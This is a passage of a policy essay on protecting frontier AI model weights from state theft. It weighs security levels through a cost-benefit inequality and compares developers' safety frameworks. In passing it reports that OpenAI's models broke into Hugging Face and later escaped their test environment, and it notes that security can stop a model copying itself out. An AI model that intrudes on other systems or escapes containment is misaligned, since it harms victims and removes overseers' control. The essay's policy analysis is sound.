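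Each evaluator also gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, and that in May attackers systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an intelligence service might obtain more. The safest arrangement is for evaluators to leave all their material with the developer and take away only a written report. Someone then has to check the report for secrets, and if the developer does this, it gets another opportunity to redact the report.

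The terms of access can reduce that problem. When METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, the company could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing. For the acceleration study, METR at least had the right to disclose the redactions. An SL5 facility could keep that right and add an independent reviewer who may remove only what would help someone steal the weights or copy a protected method.

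Inspectors with security clearances could see material too sensitive for a private evaluator, and the company couldn't dismiss them if a law gave them the right to enter. They would be less useful to the public if their findings were also secret. An intermediate option is to give the evidence to a legislature in confidence. After Anthropic refused to give his committee the unredacted METR report, Byrne (2026) asked on 4 December for a confidential copy within a week. A confidential copy would let elected representatives check the reasoning without publishing it, although a parliamentary office is much easier to break into than an SL5 facility.

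A duty to disclose capabilities would be the simplest measure to reconcile with SL5. Developers could be required to publish a single page giving an internal model's scores on specified tests, whether it had crossed a warning threshold, and the date most of their staff began using it. States could use this information to choose which model to steal, but good protection reduces the added risk. Suppose disclosure raises the chance of a serious attempt from 50% to 60%. If 40% of attempts succeed, the chance of theft rises from 20% to 24%. If SL5 has cut the success rate to 5%, the chance of theft rises only from 2.5% to 3%. A well-protected developer therefore has less excuse for hiding what its models can do.

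### What governments bring with them

Nevo's plan for SL5 relies on government agencies for threat warnings, test attacks and help with vetting staff. A company may be unable to reach SL5 without these agencies, since even one with excellent security engineers may not know which foreign service is targeting it.

Involving agencies also brings classification, which is stricter than commercial confidentiality. A company can choose to publish its own secrets, but it can't lawfully publish classified information without the government's permission, and an employee who leaks it may commit a crime. Anthropic is currently free to share the missing evidence Byrne is asking for. If the US government had classified that evidence, Anthropic would need its permission to share it with a British committee.

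This secrecy already extends to some of the rules. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but chose not to release it. There may be good reasons to hide particular test questions, since developers could train for them, but hiding the whole framework also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government is testing for the right things.

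Other parts of government push towards disclosure. Anthropic and other companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A government that helps to build SL5 facilities could decide in advance to keep test results and serious incidents unclassified, and to let a legislative committee see the record of how officials and companies use the models. Such rules would be much harder to add later, when the people with most reason to ask for the information might not be allowed to know that it exists.

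## How much protection is justified, and for which models

A security measure is worth taking if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than everything it costs. The inequality from the first section expresses this:

$$(p_0 - p_1) \cdot V \cdot T > C + H$$

How much protection is justified can be worked out only for a particular decision. Suppose a leading developer now at SL3 could keep the weights of its best model at SL4 for one year. Then $p_0$ is the chance that some state steals the weights during that year at SL3, and $p_1$ is the chance at SL4. $V$ is the monthly harm to everyone except the thief, counting only the harm from what the stolen model adds to the thief's existing staff and models. The lead $T$ also ends once the state could have stolen an equal model from a less careful competitor. $C$ is the developer's cost in money and delayed research, and $H$ is the harm to outsiders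 from extra secrecy and concentrated power.

The table shows the decision worked out for a sceptic and for an advocate. Their leads of five and eight months are the lags of six and nine months discussed earlier, minus one month for setup. All the other figures are invented.

| Illustrative figures for one year | Sceptic | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft at SL3 → at SL4 | 20% → 5% | 50% → 10% |
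| Added harm per month ($V$) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Thief's lead ($T$) | 5 months | 8 months |
| Loss from a theft ($V \cdot T$) | $5 billion | $80 billion |
| Loss that SL4 prevents, on average | $0.75 billion | $32 billion |
| Cost to the developer ($C$) | $5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Harm to outsiders ($H$) | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Is SL4 worth it? | No: $0.75 billion < $6 billion | Yes: $32 billion > $4 billion |

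Swapping one figure at a time between the columns shows that the disagreement over $V$ matters most. If the sceptic accepts only the advocate's $V$, SL4 prevents a loss of $7.5 billion and becomes worthwhile. With the advocate's chances of theft instead, it prevents a loss of $2 billion, which is still less than its cost. The advocate's longer lead raises the sceptic's figure to only $1.2 billion, and the advocate's lower costs don't change the sceptic's answer either. $V$ is also the only single swap that changes the advocate's answer. At the sceptic's $1 billion a month, SL4 prevents $3.2 billion of loss and costs $4 billion.

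This happens partly because the two people disagree tenfold about $V$ and by less than a factor of three about everything else. Those gaps fairly reflect the evidence. A probability can't exceed 100%, and most published lags are between four and twelve months, but nobody has measured how much more harm a state could do with a stolen model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If one such event costs $200 billion, the sceptic's loss of $5 billion is equivalent to a 2.5% chance that a theft leads to one, and the advocate's $80 billion to a 40% chance. SL4 becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds 20% on the sceptic's other figures, or 5% on the advocate's. Two people who both put the chance of such an event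 after a theft at 10% could therefore still disagree about SL4, but they would be disagreeing about the chance of theft, the lead and the costs.

### Why a company may spend too little

The table adds up losses to everyone, but the developer makes the decision. The developer bears nearly all of $C$ but only part of the loss. It might lose some customers, contracts and reputation after a theft. If a state uses the stolen model to break into power companies or read another government's messages, the victims bear most of the harm.

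Suppose the developer accepts the advocate's figures and expects to bear 5% of the loss. A theft would then cost it $4 billion. SL4 lowers the chance of theft by 40 percentage points, so it saves the developer $1.6 billion on average but costs it $3.5 billion. A developer that considers only its own interests will decline, although the measure would reduce the world's losses by $32 billion on average. It would pay voluntarily only if its share of the loss were above about 11%. A subsidy of $2 billion would also change the decision.

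Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a proposal from June 2026, notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. A cost of $3.5 billion would be 0.4% of OpenAI's valuation, though a company can't spend its valuation. The proposal expresses hope that companies and their staff will pay for security research because many of them care about catastrophic risks. It also notes that both companies are public benefit corporations, which are allowed to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, but it predicts that this legal form will come under more pressure once the companies go public.

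OpenAI's behaviour last summer shows that a developer will sometimes make large sacrifices. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

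But that incident was public, and another company was the victim. A quiet theft of weights might never become known, so it would put much less pressure on the developer. OpenAI's new isolation measures should also make theft harder, but the company introduced them mainly to contain its own models.

Competition makes underspending more likely. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the damage, but the least careful competitor can still influence how much protection everyone else provides.

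A rule for all developers would remove much of that pressure. In October, OpenAI asked governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). This request is consistent with OpenAI finding protection easier to afford when its competitors must pay for it too.

Outsiders bear most of the harm in $H$, so a company choosing between two equally effective security measures has little reason to avoid the more secretive one. A subsidy for security could make this worse unless it came with disclosure rules.

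### SL5 for every frontier model now

The case for SL5 is strongest if a model is already the target of a leading power's top-priority operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop. Suppose such an operation has a 60% chance of success against SL4 and a 20% chance against SL5. Using the advocate's figure of $80 billion for the loss, moving from SL4 to SL5 reduces the expected loss by another $32 billion, which would justify very expensive buildings.

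If no such operation is under way, SL4 already reduces the chance of theft to 10% in the advocate's column, so even a perfect defence could prevent only another $8 billion of loss. The developer can't tell whether an operation is under way, because a foreign government makes that decision and has good reason to hide it. Advocates can reasonably say that a developer should prepare for the worse case, since it can never recall a stolen copy.

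The demand for SL5 *now* is harder to defend. The SL5 Task Force aims for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, so a developer required to meet the standard immediately would have to withdraw its models from the public and perhaps stop using some of them itself. The losses would then include everything people do with those models.

A rule for every frontier model also does not account for how quickly the lead shrinks. If the lead is five months, as the sceptic says, a model stolen five months after release is worth nothing to the thief, but the developer would still have to protect it as strictly as one it finished yesterday.

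### SL4 or more for the riskiest internal models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security". Each company would identify the internal models that pose more risk than its leading public model, and protect them at least well enough to stop OC4 attackers, who run standard state operations. The companies would commit to this jointly in their safety policies, with technical and financial help from the US government.

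The process has three steps:

1. The company lists all its internal models. These include models built for AI research or monitoring, versions without refusals, and versions that assist more freely with sensitive work such as hacking. They also include "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour.
2. An automated check decides which of them need full testing. A company may never have tested a small internal variant, because it never planned to release it.
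3. For each model that needs testing, the company assesses what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, and what would happen if the model itself acted against the company.

This approach spends money on the models for which $V$ and $T$ are probably largest. It should also be cheaper than protecting a product, which needs more copies and sends out far more data. The company would learn how SL4 affects its work before applying it more widely. Part of the work has already begun. According to the proposal, one of Anthropic's published controls, the list of approved programs, is already an SL4 measure, and Anthropic's limit on outgoing data comes close to being one.

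Stronger security around an internal model can also stop the model from copying itself out, a benefit the inequality omits. This looked more relevant a month later, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment.

The main limitation of differential security is that a thief can wait until the protection drops. In the earlier example of a model that its developer uses internally for four months, a theft on the first day gave the state a nine-month lead, and a theft on release day gave it a five-month lead. If the developer drops from SL4 to SL3 at release, the state can still get the five-month lead by stealing the model then. Differential security therefore removes at most four of the nine months, unless the stronger protection continues after release.

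The models on the list also pose different kinds of danger. A thief who steals the public version of a model from an SL3 system can usually train its refusals away, so strong protection for the version without refusals achieves little. The assessment should therefore compare each internal model with what a thief could make from the public one. By that test, a more capable unreleased model deserves priority over a more permissive copy of a released one.

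### SL3 with steady improvement

Many security measures work against both criminals and states, and developers have not finished the basic ones. Reviews reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It makes little sense to build a shielded room while an attacker can get in through an employee's stolen account. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He told a congressional hearing in June that the new abilities of frontier models do not require new security practices (*The AI Security Landscape*). He recommended familiar ones, including several layers of defence, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and regular test attacks.

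OpenAI's plans fit this approach. On 2 November, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint", in which researchers from the firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. If AI makes such work much cheaper, a developer could improve its security faster than its spending suggests.

But a long series of small improvements may never be enough to stop states, because developers can't build shielded buildings or redesign chips in short bursts of work. Attackers can also use better models, so a developer has to keep improving its security just to stay as well protected as it was.

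Meserole testified that the hacking skills of Mythos and GPT-5.5 followed long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone. If developers can forecast dangerous abilities that well, they can also set a date by which they will need SL4 and work backwards from it. Without such a date, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer relying on "steady improvement" is on schedule.

### Making society harder to harm

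Governments and companies can also lower $V$ instead of $p_0$ by fixing software faster, replacing old encryption, and preparing hospitals and power companies to recover from an attack. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

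Resilience helps whether an attacker gets its model by theft, distillation, download or its own research, and it keeps helping after the head start from a theft has ended. Using the advocate's figures over two years, suppose that a hostile state would get an equal model after eight months even without a theft. It would then have the ability for 16 months anyway, and a 50% chance of a theft at the start would add four more on average. If the harm would otherwise stay at $10 billion a month, defences that reduce it to $8 billion would save $2 billion a month over those 20 months, or $40 billion in total. That is slightly more than the $32 billion that SL4 saves in the same column.

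Weight security and resilience can also work together, because delaying a theft gives others more time to prepare. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments published in June, Anthropic (2026) similarly argued for acting early because the most consequential measures, such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, take years to build. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage.

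The long preparation time is also a weakness. A developer can encrypt its own weights this month, but improving the defences of thousands of local water companies requires money and staff that many of them lack. Incentives are also worse than for weight security, because each organisation that delays its repairs exposes others to harm, and nobody is responsible for the total harm.

Resilience helps least against the theft Aschenbrenner feared, in which a state uses a stolen model to automate AI research. Better-protected hospitals would not slow that state down. Someone worried mainly about hacking could therefore put much of the money into resilience, but someone worried about a race to superintelligence would still want to protect the weights.

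### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI's rules look the strictest on paper. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework set out security controls only for the lower "High" level, and OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. The High controls include strict limits on access, outside audits and staff on call around the clock, but OpenAI did not name the class of attacker they should stop.

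On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It strengthened the encryption and other protection of the weights, and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new requirements. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later. It has since given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

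Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads the rule. On a generous reading, the new requirements were the missing standard, and OpenAI stopped whatever fell short of them. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, and the company keeps a more detailed internal report on its safeguards. On a stricter reading, the rule called for a halt to further development, and OpenAI halted only part of it.

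OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether "Critical" security is closer to SL3 or SL5. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes two paragraphs to security controls. They mention limits on outgoing data, tools for detecting theft of the weights, and a programme against disloyal insiders, but no RAND level or class of attacker.

OpenAI's account of the danger in *Path to Astra* (2026) also gives theft little attention. The paper identifies malicious use by people and unauthorised actions by the model as the two pathways to severe harm that the company has to cover. Much of the work it describes went into refusals and monitoring, neither of which would restrain a thief who had the weights.

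The Critical rating measures whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. $V$ depends on how much that adds to a state's existing abilities, so the rating alone does not show that the model needs SL4 or SL5. But OpenAI warns in its framework that a model at this level could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. A company that believes this should find it hard to defend a $V$ as low as the sceptic's. If $V$ is the advocate's $10 billion a month, SL4 is worthwhile in both columns of the table.

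Google DeepMind ties its recommendations directly to RAND's scale. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL4 for largely automated AI research, about SL3 for systems slightly short of that, and as little as SL2 for some other abilities. Under these recommendations, a Google model that hacked as well as Astra but could not do research on its own would not need SL4, whereas the same hacking ability triggers a halt under OpenAI's rule.

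Google's numbers make its approach easier to check than OpenAI's, but they are less binding. Google described them as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Anthropic's 2025 policy promised protection against states once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. That protection is still missing, although METR thought the models of July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic continues to release more capable models and now deals with the gap mainly by disclosing it in its risk reports and roadmap, which is more candid than OpenAI's two paragraphs.

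Anthropic proposed legislation that would require large developers to maintain a security programme that is robust to external and insider threats and "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would have to test their defences regularly, give a government agency the details on request, and report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, though earlier reporting would help governments. The reports would be exempt from public records laws.

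The proposal sets no minimum level of security. "Scaled to the consequences" describes the left side of the inequality without estimating it, so a sceptic and an advocate could both claim to comply while spending very different amounts. The civil penalties that Anthropic lists are for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, not for weak security.

Anthropic's own defences might not satisfy a strict reading of its proposal. The company wants the law to require protection against insiders and calls weights a target for "sophisticated state actors", but its published security goal excludes both sophisticated insiders and states. An agency could close this gap by naming the attackers that each class of model must withstand. This would also define OpenAI's "Critical" standard in terms that outsiders could check.
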